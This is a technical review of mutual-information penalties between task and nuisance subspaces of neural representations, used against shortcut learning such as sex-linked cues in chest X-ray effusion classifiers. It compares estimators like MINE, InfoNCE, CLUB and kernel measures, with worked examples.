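# Minimising mutual information between parts of a representation to counter spurious correlations: the method, its estimators and its record

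## Spurious correlations and the idea of penalising shared information

A spurious correlation is a statistical link between a cue and a label that holds in a model's training data but may not hold elsewhere. Neural networks readily learn to use such cues, and a classifier that relies on one can look accurate until the data change. One family of remedies changes the network's representation, the vector of numbers it computes from an input before making a prediction. The designer splits this vector into a part for the task and a part for the unwanted cue, and adds a penalty to the training loss for any mutual information (MI) between them. MI measures statistical dependence and is zero only when two variables are independent. If the penalty works, the task part contains no information about the cue, and predictions made from it should stay accurate when the cue stops being informative.

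Take a network that classifies chest X-rays for pleural effusion, a build-up of fluid around the lungs. Suppose that nearly all the training patients with effusion are men and nearly all those without it are women. A network can recognise sex from a chest X-ray very well, so it can score highly without ever finding the fluid. Müller, Fay and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Dependence Measures to Prevent Shortcut Learning in Medical Imaging*, built this situation from CheXpert, a public collection of chest radiographs, by choosing which images to keep:

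| | No effusion | Effusion |
|---|---|---|
| Female | 10,400 | 546 |
| Male | 546 | 10,400 |

They trained a network on these images without any remedy and measured its AUROC, the chance (here in per cent) that the classifier gives a random patient with effusion a higher score than a random patient without. Random guessing gets 50. The network reached 98.5 on held-out images with the same correlation, 80.5 on a balanced test set, where sex and effusion were unrelated, and 45.8 on an inverted one, where most of the patients with effusion were women. A classifier that detected only sex would get 50 on the balanced set, so the network had learned something about fluid. But between a woman with effusion and a healthy man, it was slightly more likely to give the man the higher score. A developer who tested only on held-out images from the same collection would have seen only the 98.5.

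Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, defend a 95 per cent correlation as realistic by citing a widely used set of COVID-19 radiographs. Almost all the positive images came from a single source, and the negative ones came from other hospitals and periods. Models learned the annotations and image borders that identified the source.

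### Why ordinary training picks up the cue

Ordinary training minimises the average error on the training images. The rule "men have effusion" is right for 95 per cent of them, and the loss has no term that penalises using sex. This explains why a network would learn the rule, but not yet why it keeps using sex when the fluid is also visible.

Sometimes the cue carries information that the legitimate features lack. Halder, Hamman and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Spuriousness of Biased Datasets Using Partial Information Decomposition*, propose to measure the spuriousness of a dataset as the information about the label that the spurious features contain and the core features do not. In Waterbirds, a standard set of bird photographs in which most waterbirds appear against water, they found that this quantity exceeded any information in the core features. Noise can have a similar effect.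 If an X-ray shows the fluid only faintly, knowing the patient's sex improves the guess, and the best predictor for the training distribution will use it. Funke, Vicol and colleagues (2021), in *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts*, work this out exactly for linear regression.

But a network can learn to rely on a cue that adds no information about the label. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) proves this for a two-layer network trained by stochastic gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights in small steps on batches of data. The inputs are long strings of +1s and −1s. The label depends only on whether the first two entries differ, while the third entry matches the label in all but a small minority of examples. Since the first two entries determine the label, Halder and colleagues'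 measure would be zero here. The network still learns the third entry first, and exponentially fast. Once it classifies the majority by a wide margin, learning slows and the true rule stays suppressed. As the strings get longer, accuracy tends to 1 on the majority and to 0 on the minority, even with roughly as much data as the network would need to learn the true rule without the cue.

The proof requires the minority's share to shrink towards zero as the strings get longer. For a fixed share, such as the 5 per cent in the X-ray table, LaBonte and Muthukumar have only preliminary evidence. It suggests a milder outcome, in which the network eventually learns the true rule but also retains the cue. That looks more like the X-ray network, which had learned some of both.

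How strong must the cue be? *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026) gives a condition for the first moments of training in a simple model. Let the core signal have strength βc and the cue strength βs, and let a share α of the examples follow the correlation. The network's response to the cue then grows faster exactly when

βs(2α − 1) > βc.

At α = 0.95 the factor in brackets is 0.9, so early in training the model learns sex faster than the fluid if sex is more than about 11 per cent stronger as a signal. At α = 0.5 the factor is zero, so the model cannot learn sex faster. Rebalancing, which means resampling the training data until label and cue are uncorrelated, is therefore the obvious alternative to any penalty.

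The amount of data also affects which rule a learner uses. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as compression, in which a learner keeps a simple rule until encoding its errors takes more bits than stating a more complex rule. In the X-ray table, the sex rule leaves 1,092 exceptions. With ten times as many images it would leave 10,920, but a description of what fluid looks like would be no longer than before. On a partly synthetic benchmark, Marty and colleagues found that networks moved between features as optimal compression predicts.

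### Measuring the dependence

The encoder is the part of the network that turns an image x into its representation z. In this literature, a subspace is a block of the entries of z. Here z = (z1, z2), where z1 is the task subspace, for predicting effusion (y1), and z2 is the nuisance subspace, for predicting sex (y2). Sex is the nuisance attribute, the property that is spuriously correlated with the label. An environment is a source of data with its own distribution, such as one hospital, and the relation between y1 and y2 may change between environments.

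The mutual information between the two subspaces is

I(z1; z2) = D_KL( p(z1, z2) ‖ p(z1) p(z2) ) = E[ ln ( p(z1, z2) / (p(z1) p(z2)) ) ].

D_KL is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average log-ratio between two distributions. Here it compares the joint distribution of z1 and z2 with the distribution they would have if they were independent. With natural logarithms, MI is measured in nats, and one bit is ln 2, or about 0.69 nats. Unlike a correlation coefficient, MI also captures nonlinear dependence, which matters because a network can encode a cue nonlinearly.

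The same formula applies to the labels themselves. Of the 21,892 images in the table, a share of 0.475 falls in each large cell and 0.025 in each small one. Half the patients are women and half have effusion, so independence would put 0.25 in every cell. Hence

I(y1; y2) = 2 × 0.475 × ln(0.475/0.25) + 2 × 0.025 × ln(0.025/0.25) ≈ 0.610 − 0.115 = 0.495 nats.

Two evenly split yes-or-no variables can share at most 0.693 nats, so sex supplies about 71 per cent of the information needed to know the diagnosis. The MI is zero in a balanced test set, but it is 0.495 nats again in an inverted one because swapping the columns of the table leaves the sum unchanged. MI measures the strength of a dependence, not its direction. *Learning Not to Learn* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2018) defines a biased dataset as one where the MI between cue and label is large in training and close to zero at test. The inverted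 X-ray set is a harsher test, and it falls outside this definition because its MI is as high as in training.

Conditional mutual information (CMI) is the dependence that remains between two variables once a third is known:

I(z1; z2 | y) = E_y[ D_KL( p(z1, z2 | y) ‖ p(z1 | y) p(z2 | y) ) ].

Two quantities can become less dependent once a third is known. Funke and colleagues illustrate this with the link between a country's chocolate consumption and its number of Nobel laureates per head, which weakens once the country's wealth is known. Conditioning can also strengthen a dependence. In the X-ray example, if an encoder puts exactly the diagnosis in z1 and exactly the sex in z2, the mutual information between the two subspaces is 0.495 nats, all of which comes from the choice of patients. The conditional mutual information given the diagnosis is zero, because z1 no longer varies once the diagnosis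 is known.

### The penalised objective

Müller and Berens write the training problem as a choice of encoder and two linear classifiers, C1 and C2, that minimises

½ [ CE(y1, C1(z1)) + CE(y2, C2(z2)) ] + λ I(z1; z2).

CE is cross-entropy, the usual classification loss, and λ is a number the designer sets. In their networks, z had four entries, two for each subspace. Nobody can compute the MI of such learned features exactly, so in practice an auxiliary network estimates it.

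The first cross-entropy term rewards the encoder for putting information about effusion into z1, and the second rewards it for putting information about sex into z2. Without the second term, the encoder could make z2 constant, and the penalty would be zero even if z1 contained information about sex. The second term prevents this by making z2 a stand-in for sex. If z2 determines sex exactly, then I(z1; y2) cannot exceed I(z1; z2), because a variable computed from z2 cannot contain more information about z1 than z2 does. Driving the penalty to zero then removes information about sex from z1. If z2 captures sex only partly, the guarantee is correspondingly weaker.

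At λ = 0 the encoder still learns from both labels, but nothing keeps information about sex out of z1. When Müller and Berens trained a network this way on the X-rays, a new classifier predicted sex from z1 with 85 per cent accuracy and effusion with only 68 per cent.

At very large λ the penalty far outweighs the classification loss. The surest way to bring MI to zero is to make one subspace constant, but a constant z1 cannot be used to distinguish patients. The ideal encoder above, with the diagnosis in z1 and the sex in z2, has no classification loss and an MI of 0.495. An encoder that keeps sex in z2 but makes z1 constant has no MI and a classification loss of ½ ln 2, about 0.347. This second encoder already has the lower total loss when λ exceeds 0.347/0.495, or about 0.70.

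The useful values of λ lie somewhere in between, and ordinary validation data are a poor guide to them because they share the spurious correlation. In Müller and colleagues' experiment, the penalised network scored 93.8 on validation images against 98.5 for the unpenalised one, so tuning λ on that score would have switched the penalty off. In *Learning Unbiased Representations via Mutual Information Backpropagation*, Ragonesi, Volpi and colleagues (2020) suggest choosing, among models that fit the training data well, the one with the lowest estimated MI, though the reliability of this choice depends on the accuracy of the estimate.

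### Two forms of the penalty, and the labels they need

Kim and colleagues and Ragonesi and colleagues use a different penalty from the one above. They do not divide the representation. They penalise the MI between all of z and the labelled attribute:

CE(y1, C(z)) + λ I(z; y2).

Ragonesi and colleagues derive this from the hard constraint I(z; y2) = 0, which they relax into a penalty. Kim and colleagues rewrite the MI as H(y2) − H(y2 | z), where H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The data fix H(y2), which is ln 2 for the X-rays, so minimising the MI amounts to making the patient's sex as uncertain as possible given z. The information should then disappear from the network's representation, whereas in the subspace form it moves to z2.

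*Learning Bias-Invariant Representation by Cross-Sample Mutual Information Minimization* (Zhu, Zheng and colleagues, 2021) argues for penalising the information shared between two sets of learned features, because labels are coarse. If a digit classifier must ignore colour, removing the dependence on the label "red" may leave a dependence on pink or ruby, whereas learned colour features can reflect how close the shades are. The method therefore compares the task features of one image with the colour features of other images of similar colour. This makes the penalty broader, because a nuisance subspace for sex may also encode body size or breast tissue, and z1 must then be independent of all of it, including anything that helps with the diagnosis.

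Both forms of the penalty need the task label and the nuisance attribute for the training images. The subspace penalty itself contains no label, but z2 encodes sex only because it is trained with the sex labels. Müller and colleagues call this requirement for labels a key limitation of every method they compared. Kim and colleagues would also accept other metadata about the bias, such as statistics. Neither form needs the attribute at deployment, and Zhu and colleagues discard the branch that predicts it at that point.

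When there are several nuisance attributes, the designer must name each one in advance. *MIMM-X* (Fay, Reguigui and colleagues, 2025) gives each attribute its own block of the representation and penalises a single MI value between the task block and all the other blocks together, so a cue that nobody has named gets no block. Müller and Berens warn that a model may learn another shortcut once training has stopped it from using the first, so an X-ray network that can no longer use the patient's sex might start to use hospital markings.

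### Where the idea came from

The criterion is older than deep learning. *Independent component analysis, A new concept?* (1994) described a search for the linear transformation that makes the components of a random vector as independent as possible, with mutual information as the starting point for measuring independence. Independent component analysis assumes that the sources behind the data are independent, but effusion and sex in the X-ray table are not. Later methods adopted the criterion without this assumption, and Funke and colleagues consider that the methods' basic flaw.

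The aim of hiding a chosen attribute came from research on fairness. *Learning Fair Representations* (Zemel, Wu and colleagues, 2013) treated fair classification as the search for a representation that balances two competing goals, preserving the data well and concealing who belongs to a protected group. *The Variational Fair Autoencoder* (Louizos, Swersky and colleagues, 2015) encouraged independence between the representation and a sensitive or nuisance factor, and added an explicit penalty on any remaining dependence. In the same month, Edwards and Storkey (2015), in *Censoring Representations with an Adversary*, trained a second network to predict the sensitive variable from the representation, and trained the encoder to make that prediction fail.

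Work on moving a classifier between datasets had used a similar contest. *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation* (2014) introduced the gradient reversal layer. A second classifier learns to tell which dataset an input came from, and the layer flips the sign of that classifier's gradient before it reaches the encoder, so the encoder learns to make the datasets indistinguishable. In *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015) based this approach on an earlier theorem, which bounds the error on new data by the sum of the error on the training data, a measure of how easily a classifier can tell the two datasets apart, and further terms. One of those terms is small only if a single classifier can do well on both datasets, which making the datasets look alike does not ensure. The method requires knowing which dataset each input belongs to,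 but it requires no task labels from the new dataset.

Kim and colleagues applied these ideas to dataset bias in 2018. Their stated objective was to minimise mutual information (MI), but they still trained with an adversary and gradient reversal. In March 2020 Ragonesi and colleagues replaced the adversary with a neural estimator of MI. They argued that they could train the estimator to convergence before every encoder update, whereas an adversary that becomes too good leaves the encoder almost no gradient to learn from. In 2021 Zhu and colleagues instead penalised the MI between two sets of learned features. *Avoiding shortcut-learning by mutual information minimization in deep learning-based image processing* (Fay, Cobos and colleagues, 2023) applied this penalty to medical images, for one nuisance attribute at a time, under the name MIMM. MIMM-X extended the method to several attributes.

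## How the penalty is computed

The penalised objective contains the term I(z1; z2), an average log-ratio of two probability densities. When z1 and z2 are outputs of a neural network, neither density has a known formula, and training provides only samples, one pair (z1, z2) per X-ray. As Belghazi, Baratin and colleagues (2018) note in *Mutual Information Neural Estimation*, exact computation is feasible only for discrete variables, such as the four-cell table of effusion and sex, and for a few families of known distributions. Older estimators, which sort the samples into bins or measure distances between neighbouring points, become unreliable as the number of dimensions grows. They are also hard to differentiate, as Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2020) point out in *CLUB*, and the encoder is trained using gradients. Newer methods therefore train a second network to provide a bound on the MI,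 and use the gradient of that bound to train the encoder.

### The Donsker–Varadhan bound and MINE

The MI is D_KL(P ‖ Q), where P is the joint distribution of z1 and z2 and Q is the product of their marginals. Both distributions are easy to sample. A sample from P pairs z1 and z2 from the same patient, while a sample from Q pairs z1 from one patient with z2 from another picked at random, which breaks any link between them.

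Now let T be any function that gives a pair (z1, z2) a score. The Donsker–Varadhan bound is

D_KL(P ‖ Q) ≥ E_P[T] − ln E_Q[e^T].

The proof uses T to reweight Q into a new distribution G = Q e^T / Z, where Z = E_Q[e^T] makes the probabilities add up to one. Then ln(G/Q) = T − ln Z, and its average over P is the right-hand side of the bound. Subtracting that average from D_KL(P ‖ Q) = E_P[ln(P/Q)] leaves E_P[ln(P/G)], which is D_KL(P ‖ G). A KL divergence is never negative, so the bound holds. The difference is zero when G equals P, which happens when T is ln(P/Q) plus any constant.

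In the X-ray example, suppose z1 is exactly the diagnosis and z2 exactly the sex. The common combinations (men with effusion, women without) make up 95 per cent of true pairs but only 50 per cent of shuffled ones. If T is 1 for a common combination and 0 for a rare one, the bound is 0.95 − ln(0.5e + 0.5) ≈ 0.33 nats, below the true mutual information of 0.495. If T is instead ln 19 ≈ 2.94 for a common combination, the bound is 2.80 − ln 10 ≈ 0.495, which matches the true value. The number 19 is the ratio of 0.95/0.5 to 0.05/0.5, so this T is the true log-ratio shifted by a constant.

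Nobody knows the right T for learned features, so Belghazi and colleagues search for it. Their Mutual Information Neural Estimator (MINE) makes T a neural network, usually called the critic, and adjusts its weights to push the bound as high as possible. On a batch of N patients the estimate is

Î = (1/N) Σᵢ T(z1(i), z2(i)) − ln[ (1/N) Σᵢ exp T(z1(i), z2(s(i))) ],

where s shuffles the patients. Gradient ascent on Î raises the scores of true pairs and lowers those of shuffled pairs. If z1 and z2 are independent, the two kinds of pair have the same distribution and no critic can do better than zero, apart from chance patterns in the batch.

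MINE subtracts the logarithm of a batch average, which is, on average, lower than the logarithm of the true mean, so for a given critic the estimate comes out too high on average. Poole, Ozair and colleagues (2019), in *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information*, conclude that MINE's finite-sample estimates are neither upper nor lower bounds on MI. The logarithm also biases the gradient from a small batch. Belghazi and colleagues reduce this bias by replacing the batch average in the gradient's denominator with a moving average over recent batches. They introduced the correction as a heuristic, and Poole and colleagues later showed that it yields the gradient of a different, valid lower bound.

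### Two other lower bounds

The bound named after Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan (NWJ) removes the logarithm. For any positive x, ln x ≤ x/e, with equality at x = e. Applying this to ln E_Q[e^T] gives

I(z1; z2) ≥ E_P[T] − E_Q[e^(T−1)].

Every term is now a plain average, so a batch gives an unbiased estimate of both the bound and its gradient. However, NWJ never exceeds the Donsker–Varadhan value for the same critic and can fall far below it. Adding a constant to T doesn't change the Donsker–Varadhan bound, but the best critic for NWJ is exactly 1 + ln(P/Q), so the network must also learn the correct overall level. The critic above that scored common combinations 2.94 and rare ones 0 gave the exact MI with Donsker–Varadhan, but with NWJ it gives 2.80 − 10/e ≈ −0.88. *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation* (2025) places the two at opposite ends of a continuous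 family of bounds, where Donsker–Varadhan is the tightest and NWJ the loosest.

InfoNCE comes from contrastive learning, where the usual aim is to increase MI. It turns estimation into a matching task. For each of K patients, the critic scores that patient's z1 against every z2 in the batch, including the true partner:

I(z1; z2) ≥ E[ (1/K) Σᵢ ln( exp T(z1(i), z2(i)) / ( (1/K) Σⱼ exp T(z1(i), z2(j)) ) ) ].

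The InfoNCE estimate is ln K minus the cross-entropy loss of a classifier that tries to pick the right z2 out of K candidates. *On Mutual Information in Contrastive Learning for Visual Representations* (2020) notes that InfoNCE reuses the true pair when it estimates the normalising term, and NWJ does not. The true pair's score therefore appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so no term can exceed ln K. This makes the estimates steadier, but they cannot register mutual information above ln K. With batches of 50, the size Müller and Berens used for the X-rays, that limit is about 3.9 nats, far above the 0.495 nats that the labels share. InfoNCE also needs K² critic evaluations per batch, while MINE can work with one shuffled partner for each true pair.

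Most neural estimators still derive from the Donsker–Varadhan formula, according to *Mutual information and task-relevant latent dimensionality* (2026), which lists MINE, InfoNCE and SMILE as the most prominent. SMILE, a variant from Song and Ermon's *Understanding the Limitations of Variational Mutual Information Estimators* (2019), clips extreme values of e^T in the average over shuffled pairs, because a few very large values can make that average erratic. The medical-imaging work on the subspace penalty uses MINE.

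### The alternating loop

The critic has to raise Î and the encoder has to lower it, so one gradient step cannot serve both. Fay and colleagues alternate in MIMM-X, and Müller and Berens follow the same schedule:

1. Take a batch of X-rays and compute z1 and z2, both classification losses and Î. Update the encoder and the classifiers to reduce the losses plus λÎ, leaving the critic's weights alone.
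2. On each of the next N_B − 1 batches, leave the encoder alone and update the critic to increase Î.
3. Return to step 1.

In the encoder step, the gradient of Î passes through the critic into z1 and z2 and moves them so that true pairs score lower and shuffled pairs score higher, which makes the two kinds of pair harder to tell apart. This also changes P and Q, so the critic's scores no longer fit the log-ratio they approximated. The critic steps refit the critic to the new log-ratio.

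Fay and colleagues set N_B to 5 for chest X-rays and 6 for brain scans, with λ = 1.5 for both, so the critic gets four or five updates for each encoder update. Ragonesi and colleagues had argued for training the critic to convergence, which takes far more updates. Fay and colleagues also rescale the classification losses during training, multiplying each loss L by (L/L̄)^α, where L̄ is the mean of all the classification losses and α is a positive exponent. Tasks that the network already does well then count for less. They found that without this rescaling, nuisance attributes that were easier to learn could dominate the main task.

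The extra steps slow training. In Müller and Berens's benchmark, the network with the MINE penalty took 52 minutes to converge on the chest X-rays, compared with 6 minutes for the unpenalised network. On a set of handwritten digits, it took 501 minutes, compared with 1 minute.

### Why a falling estimate need not mean falling MI

The proof of the Donsker–Varadhan bound gives an exact identity for any critic. If the expectations are exact,

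I(z1; z2) = (E_P[T] − ln E_Q[e^T]) + D_KL(P ‖ G).

The encoder minimises only the term in round brackets. It can do this either by reducing the MI, which is the purpose of the penalty, or by increasing D_KL(P ‖ G), which makes the critic worse and leaves the dependence in place. Federici, Ruhe and Forré (2023) use the same decomposition in *On the Effectiveness of Hybrid Mutual Information Estimation* and call D_KL(P ‖ G) the variational gap.

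The earlier critic gives the exact MI of 0.495 nats. If an encoder step then swaps the codes in z1, so that the value for "effusion" now stands for "no effusion", the swap leaves the MI unchanged. But only 5 per cent of true pairs now get the high score, so the same critic's estimate drops to 0.05 × 2.94 − ln 10 ≈ −2.16. The penalty falls by 2.65 nats, although the patient's sex is exactly as easy to infer from z1 as before.

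In a real encoder, a complete swap would raise the classification loss, because the classifier C1 would start to get every diagnosis wrong. Smaller changes of the same kind can leave that loss almost unchanged. In Müller and Berens's networks, z1 has two entries, and a linear classifier for a yes-or-no label uses only one direction in that plane. The encoder can rearrange what it stores along the other direction without affecting the diagnosis.

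The next critic steps would soon undo the advantage of a swap, since a network can easily learn the reversed scores. If the critic reached its optimum before every encoder step, the gap would be zero and the encoder would be minimising MI itself. The guarantee therefore depends entirely on the critic, and one that is too small or gets too few updates leaves a gap in which dependence can persist. Because Î does not measure this gap, detecting a critic that has lagged behind the encoder requires a separate test of the finished representation.

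This does not arise when maximising MI, because the encoder and critic are both trained to raise the same lower bound, and the true MI is at least as high as that bound. Cheng and colleagues therefore consider lower bounds unsuitable for minimisation and look for an upper bound.

### CLUB and other upper bounds

Suppose for the moment that the conditional density p(z2 | z1) is known. The MI is the average over true pairs of ln p(z2 | z1) − ln p(z2), so only p(z2) is missing. Putting any other density r(z2) in its place gives a value that is too high by D_KL(p(z2) ‖ r(z2)), and hence an upper bound. Poole and colleagues build r from the other patients in the batch, which gives the leave-one-out bound:

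I(z1; z2) ≤ E[ (1/N) Σᵢ ln( p(z2(i) | z1(i)) / ( (1/(N−1)) Σ_{j≠i} p(z2(i) | z1(j)) ) ) ].

The leave-one-out bound closely resembles InfoNCE with the known density as its critic. Poole and colleagues point out that the only difference is that InfoNCE includes the true pair in the denominator, which makes it a lower bound instead of an upper one. Cheng and colleagues found the leave-one-out bound numerically unstable when minimising it, and on one of their tasks the training loss did not fall at all.

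Their own proposal is the contrastive log-ratio upper bound (CLUB):

I_CLUB = E_P[ln p(z2 | z1)] − E_Q[ln p(z2 | z1)].

It asks how much better z1 predicts the z2 of the same patient than the z2 of a random one. Subtracting the MI leaves

I_CLUB − I = E_{z2}[ ln p(z2) − E_{z1}[ln p(z2 | z1)] ],

where z1 now comes from a random patient. By definition, p(z2) is the average of p(z2 | z1) over all z1. The term in brackets is therefore the logarithm of an average minus the average of the logarithms. Jensen's inequality says that this difference is never negative, because the logarithm is concave. So CLUB is an upper bound. It equals the MI only when p(z2 | z1) is the same for every z1, in other words under independence.

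How loose is it? Take two Gaussian variables x and y with mean 0, variance 1 and correlation ρ = 0.8. Given x, y is Gaussian with mean 0.8x and variance 1 − 0.64 = 0.36. The true MI is −½ ln(1 − 0.64) ≈ 0.51 nats. In CLUB the normalising constants cancel and only the squared prediction errors (y − 0.8x)² remain. They average 0.36 over true pairs and 1 + 0.64 = 1.64 over shuffled ones. Hence

I_CLUB = (1.64 − 0.36) / (2 × 0.36) = 0.64/0.36 ≈ 1.78 nats,

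about three and a half times the true value. The general formulas are −½ ln(1 − ρ²) for the MI and ρ²/(1 − ρ²) for CLUB:

| Correlation | True MI (nats) | CLUB (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.010 |
| 0.5 | 0.144 | 0.333 |
| 0.8 | 0.511 | 1.778 |
| 0.95 | 1.164 | 9.256 |

CLUB measures strong dependence poorly, but it is more defensible as a penalty because its estimate and the true MI shrink to zero together, with the estimate approaching twice the true MI. The designer does have to choose λ specifically for CLUB, because at a correlation of 0.95, a λ that suits the true MI would make the CLUB penalty about eight times too heavy.

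### When the conditional has to be learned

In the subspace penalty, nobody knows p(z2 | z1). A designer who adds noise to the encoder's output knows how z depends on the image, but that does not say how one half of z depends on the other. Cheng and colleagues therefore train a network q(z2 | z1) to predict z2 from z1, and put it in place of the true density:

I_vCLUB = E_P[ln q(z2 | z1)] − E_Q[ln q(z2 | z1)].

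This variational version, vCLUB, is not always an upper bound. Let R be the joint distribution that q implies, q(z2 | z1) p(z1). Writing out the definitions gives

I_vCLUB − I = D_KL(Q ‖ R) − D_KL(P ‖ R).

vCLUB stays at or above the MI exactly when R is at least as close to the true joint distribution P as to the product Q. Cheng and colleagues prove that this condition is sufficient. They add that even when it fails, the error is small if q approximates the true conditional distribution well.

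In the simplest failure, q does not depend on z1 and predicts the same distribution for every patient. The two averages in vCLUB are then equal and the result is zero, whatever the true MI. The estimate is also too low when q captures only a little of the dependence. In the Gaussian example, if q predicts y with mean ax instead of 0.8x, and has the best variance for that slope, then a = 0.2 gives a vCLUB of 0.22 nats against a true MI of 0.51. vCLUB exceeds the MI only when a is above about 0.36, a little under half the correct slope.

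More training would fix that, but it cannot fix a q of the wrong form. In their simulations, Cheng and colleagues used a Gaussian q, with a network that outputs its mean and variance. This form can fail even in a simple case where z1 is a fair coin toss. On heads, z2 is Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1; on tails, z2 is +1 or −1 with equal chance. Anyone who sees z2 knows how the coin fell, so the MI is ln 2, the maximum possible for a coin toss. But z2 has mean 0 and variance 1 in both cases, so the best Gaussian q is the same for heads and tails, and a perfectly trained vCLUB gives an estimate of zero. The same problem may affect features that form clusters, as features trained on yes-or-no labels tend to do.

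*Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) still treats vCLUB as a guaranteed bound. Its appendix presents a proof that the bound holds for any learned conditional q, but a constant q is a counterexample.

Training with vCLUB also alternates. For each batch, Cheng and colleagues first update q to make the observed z2 more likely given z1, then update the encoder to reduce vCLUB. *Intrinsic and Extrinsic Factor Disentanglement for Recommendation in Various Context Scenarios* (2025) describes the same two steps for recommender systems and explains that q is fitted first to try to make the upper bound hold. One update makes that more likely but does not ensure it. A faster, sampled version compares each true pair with one random partner instead of the whole batch. This leaves the expected value unchanged because vCLUB contains no logarithm of a sum.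 The same shortcut would bias the leave-one-out bound, which does contain one.

As with MINE, the encoder can lower the learned bound without reducing the MI. If the encoder reverses the sign of x in the Gaussian example while q stays fixed, vCLUB falls from +1.78 to −1.78, but the MI remains 0.51 nats. An upper bound that depends on a trained network is a reliable target for the encoder only while that network stays fitted to the encoder's current output.

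Results in Cheng and colleagues' paper also suggest that whether an estimator is an upper or lower bound does not by itself determine how well it works. They tested the estimators on domain adaptation, where a classifier trained on one set of images has to work on another, and separated content from domain by minimising MI. CLUB did best, but the leave-one-out bound and another upper bound did worse than all three lower bounds on most of the transfers they completed, so a stable gradient may matter as much in practice as a theoretical guarantee.

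### Penalties that replace mutual information

The penalty only has to be zero when the two subspaces are independent, so other measures of dependence can replace mutual information. Several take less computation, but some of these can also be zero when the subspaces are dependent.

| Penalty | Zero only under independence? | Needs a second network? |
|---|---|---|
| Discriminator on shuffled pairs | Yes, if the discriminator is optimal | Yes |
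| Distance correlation | Yes | No |
| HSIC with a Gaussian kernel | Yes | No |
| Orthogonality (zero covariance) | No | No |
| MMD between z1 and z2 | No | No |

A discriminator is a classifier that receives a pair (z1, z2) and predicts whether it is true or shuffled. The encoder is trained to make it fail. The adversary of Ganin and colleagues instead predicts a label from the representation. For the encoder that puts the diagnosis in z1 and the sex in z2, the best possible discriminator correctly classifies 95 per cent of the true pairs and 50 per cent of the shuffled ones. If both kinds are equally frequent, its overall accuracy is 72.5 per cent, compared with 50 per cent if z1 and z2 were independent.

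The discriminator method is closely related to MINE. The best discriminator outputs the log-ratio ln(P/Q) before this is converted into a probability. *Reducing the Variance of Variational Estimates of Mutual Information* (2020) notes that adding 1 to this log-ratio gives the best critic for NWJ. Song and Ermon describe learning the ratio by logistic regression and then inserting it into either the MINE or the NWJ formula. The discriminator's loss stays within fixed limits, which helps training, but training still alternates between the discriminator and the encoder, and an undertrained discriminator still misses dependence.

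Distance correlation needs no second network. For a batch of N patients, compute the distance between every two patients' z1 vectors and arrange the results in an N × N table. From each entry subtract the mean of its row and the mean of its column, then add the overall mean. Call the result A, and build B from z2 in the same way. Then

dCov(z1, z2) = √( (1/N²) Σᵢⱼ AᵢⱼBᵢⱼ ),

dCor(z1, z2) = dCov(z1, z2) / √( dCov(z1, z1) dCov(z2, z2) ).

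Distance correlation is large when patients who are far apart in z1 are also far apart in z2. It lies between 0 and 1, and in the population it is zero only if z1 and z2 are independent, so it detects nonlinear as well as linear relations. For the diagnosis-and-sex encoder it is 0.9. In a finite batch it is above zero even for independent variables, so a small positive value is weak evidence of dependence. It needs no critic network, which could lag behind the encoder, and the encoder gets the gradient of the measure itself. Müller and Berens's network with this penalty converged in 14 minutes on the X-rays, about a quarter of the time that MINE took. However, a measure that is zero only under independence does not necessarily give a useful gradient. On the same images, Müller and colleagues found that distance correlation had no visible effect on the separation of the subspaces, while MINE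 gave the best separation.

The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) follows a similar recipe with similarities instead of distances. A kernel k gives two vectors a similarity score; the Gaussian kernel gives 1 for identical vectors and falls towards 0 as they move apart. Let K hold the similarities between patients in z1 and L those in z2, and let H be the matrix that subtracts means. The usual estimate is

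HSIC = trace(KHLH) / (N − 1)².

With a Gaussian kernel, the population value of HSIC is zero only when the variables are independent. With a linear kernel, HSIC reduces to a sum of squared covariances, so it can also be zero when the variables are dependent but uncorrelated. If the Gaussian kernel's width is fixed, an encoder can lower the penalty without changing the MI by shrinking all its z1 vectors towards a single point. All the similarities then approach 1 and HSIC approaches zero, but the classifier can still recover the diagnosis by using larger weights. Shrinking z1 in this way does not lower distance correlation, because its denominator shrinks too.

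Orthogonality penalties are the simplest. One common form computes the covariance between every entry of z1 and every entry of z2, and penalises the sum of the squared covariances. This removes only linear dependence. If z1 is a standard Gaussian variable and z2 = z1² − 1, their covariance is zero although z1 determines z2 completely. Zero covariance implies independence when the variables are jointly Gaussian, but an encoder's output need not be Gaussian. Geometric orthogonality is a still weaker condition, because the two subspaces are separate blocks of entries in z and are therefore orthogonal by construction, however much information they share.

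Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) is a distance between two distributions, which it estimates from samples with a kernel. Müller and Berens used it to encourage independence by minimising the MMD between the distribution of z1 and the distribution of z2:

mean of k(z1(i), z1(j)) over i ≠ j + mean of k(z2(i), z2(j)) over i ≠ j − 2 × mean of k(z1(i), z2(j)) over all i, j.

MMD tests whether z1 and z2 have the same distribution, not whether they are independent. If z2 is an exact copy of z1, the population MMD is zero even though the two are completely dependent. If z1 and z2 are independent but have different spreads, the MMD is positive and the encoder is penalised even though there is no dependence to remove. In the X-ray example, suppose one subspace encodes effusion and the other encodes sex, each as +1 or −1. Half the patients have effusion and half are men, so the distributions match and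 the MMD is zero, although the subspaces share 0.495 nats of mutual information.

The formula does not depend on which z1 is paired with which z2. Shuffling the z2 vectors among the patients leaves all three means unchanged, because the third is taken over every combination of a z1 and a z2. The penalty therefore cannot measure dependence, which is the difference between true and shuffled pairs, because it has the same value for both.

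Müller and Berens report weak separation with this penalty. A new classifier could still predict sex from z1 with 82 per cent accuracy, compared with 85 per cent with no penalty. Müller and Berens suggest that kernel measures may be sensitive to the distribution of the features, but the choice of which distributions to compare is enough to explain the result. MMD does measure dependence when it compares true pairs with shuffled pairs, and with a product of kernels the squared MMD is HSIC. It also works when it compares the z1 vectors of men with those of women, because the two distributions are equal exactly when z1 is independent of sex. Louizos and colleagues used it this second way in their fair autoencoder.

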